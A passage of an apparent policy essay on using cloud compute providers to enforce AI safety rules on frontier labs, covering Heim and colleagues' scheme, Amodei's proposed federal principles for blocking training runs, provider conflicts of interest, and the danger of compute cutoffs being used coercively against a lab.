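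That division of work could help a weak board. If a safety committee had to sign a certificate before a large run, and the law required the provider to see it, executives could not simply ignore the committee. Heim and colleagues suggest something similar for government approvals, where the provider would refuse compute until the lab proved it had notified the authorities.

Very little of this has become law in the United States. Biden's order began the process by telling the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report their large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 imposes duties on labs but does not require their suppliers to check anything. The closest thing to Heim and colleagues' enforcement role is probably the restrictions on Chinese users' remote access to advanced chips that took effect in November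 2026. Those require providers to refuse customers based on where they come from, not on whether a lab follows its safety policy.

### Amodei's proposal to let government block training

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles for a federal law that Amodei outlined in his November 2026 essay. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed companies would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly an employee's access. The law would also limit how quickly labs could use new models to build better ones, and how fast capabilities advanced across the industry.

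The government could block both releases and internal training runs that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This went further than Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which covered blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous models. Lotz adds that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

These duties would fall on labs, but a law of this kind would also change what their staff could gain by leaving. In the first example of the exit model, a researcher stayed unless the chance of getting compute elsewhere was above 0.9. If the law blocked the same training run at every American lab, the value of the work elsewhere might fall from 100 to 80. The chance would then have to be above 1.125, which is impossible, so the researcher would stay even if a backer guaranteed the chips. A board can't do this alone, because its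 orders apply only within its own company. Researchers could still go abroad, which is one reason Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on other countries adopting it.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

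### Who would check the providers

Providers are poorly placed to police labs they own shares in or compete with. Google, for example, owns about 14% of Anthropic, which is also one of its largest customers and a competitor of its own lab, DeepMind. If Google had to decide whether an Anthropic training run broke the rules, it might be too lenient in order to protect its investment, or too strict in order to help DeepMind. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition problem but expect new rules to add little to it, because the rules would affect only a few very large customers. However, those customers are the frontier labs, where the conflict of interest is greatest. It would be safer for the provider to pass its records to a regulator and act only on the regulator's instructions.

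Labs that use their parent company's chips are harder to oversee through a supplier. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to them, so that a company couldn't avoid the rules by calling its compute internal, but Google, for example, would then be reporting on itself. By Epoch AI's estimates, the labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX had about 52% of the five frontier labs' compute at the end of 2025. A scheme that relied on suppliers to report honestly would therefore be self-regulation for about half of the compute it was meant to cover, unless inspectors could enter the data centres.

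Dividing work among several suppliers could also hide it. Anthropic rents from at least four companies, and each sees only its own part of the work. A regulator would have to collect records in the same format from all of them and add them up.

Privacy is a smaller problem, because the rules would apply to a handful of companies and the basic records contain no customer data. Detailed checks would be more intrusive, but Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, will eventually let a lab prove facts about a training run without revealing its code.

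### Good orders and bad ones

The same system could also have enforced Hegseth's ban. In February the cloud companies could wait, because no law required them to cut Anthropic off. If a law had already required them to act on such orders, and they had had the staff and software to do so the same day, Anthropic might have had no compute for most of the 27 days before Lin suspended the ban. Few companies could hold out for long without compute, and the board might have given up both limits well before any court ruled.

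Current technology makes this danger worse. Heim and colleagues find that providers can easily cut off a customer's whole account, but can't yet block a single model without looking at the customer's code. The easiest sanction to use is therefore the most destructive, which also makes it the most effective threat.

Amodei wants any power to block training to follow a "well-defined administrative process", to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. The unpublished June letter would presumably fail that test. The appeals court's ruling suggests that Congress would have to write the process into the law, because the judges accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections. A careful law could require a published order from an agency that does not buy AI, limit the order to one training run, and give the lab a hearing before its provider acts.

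It could also let the government order a lab to stop an activity, but bar it from ordering a supplier to withhold chips until the lab agreed to a demand to act. Most mission constraints are promises not to do something, so this would protect them better than a general power over compute. An official could still cite safety to block a lab's training run when the real aim was to get better terms on a military contract. A judge could prevent that only by asking why the official had acted, and the two courts in Anthropic's case disagreed on that question.
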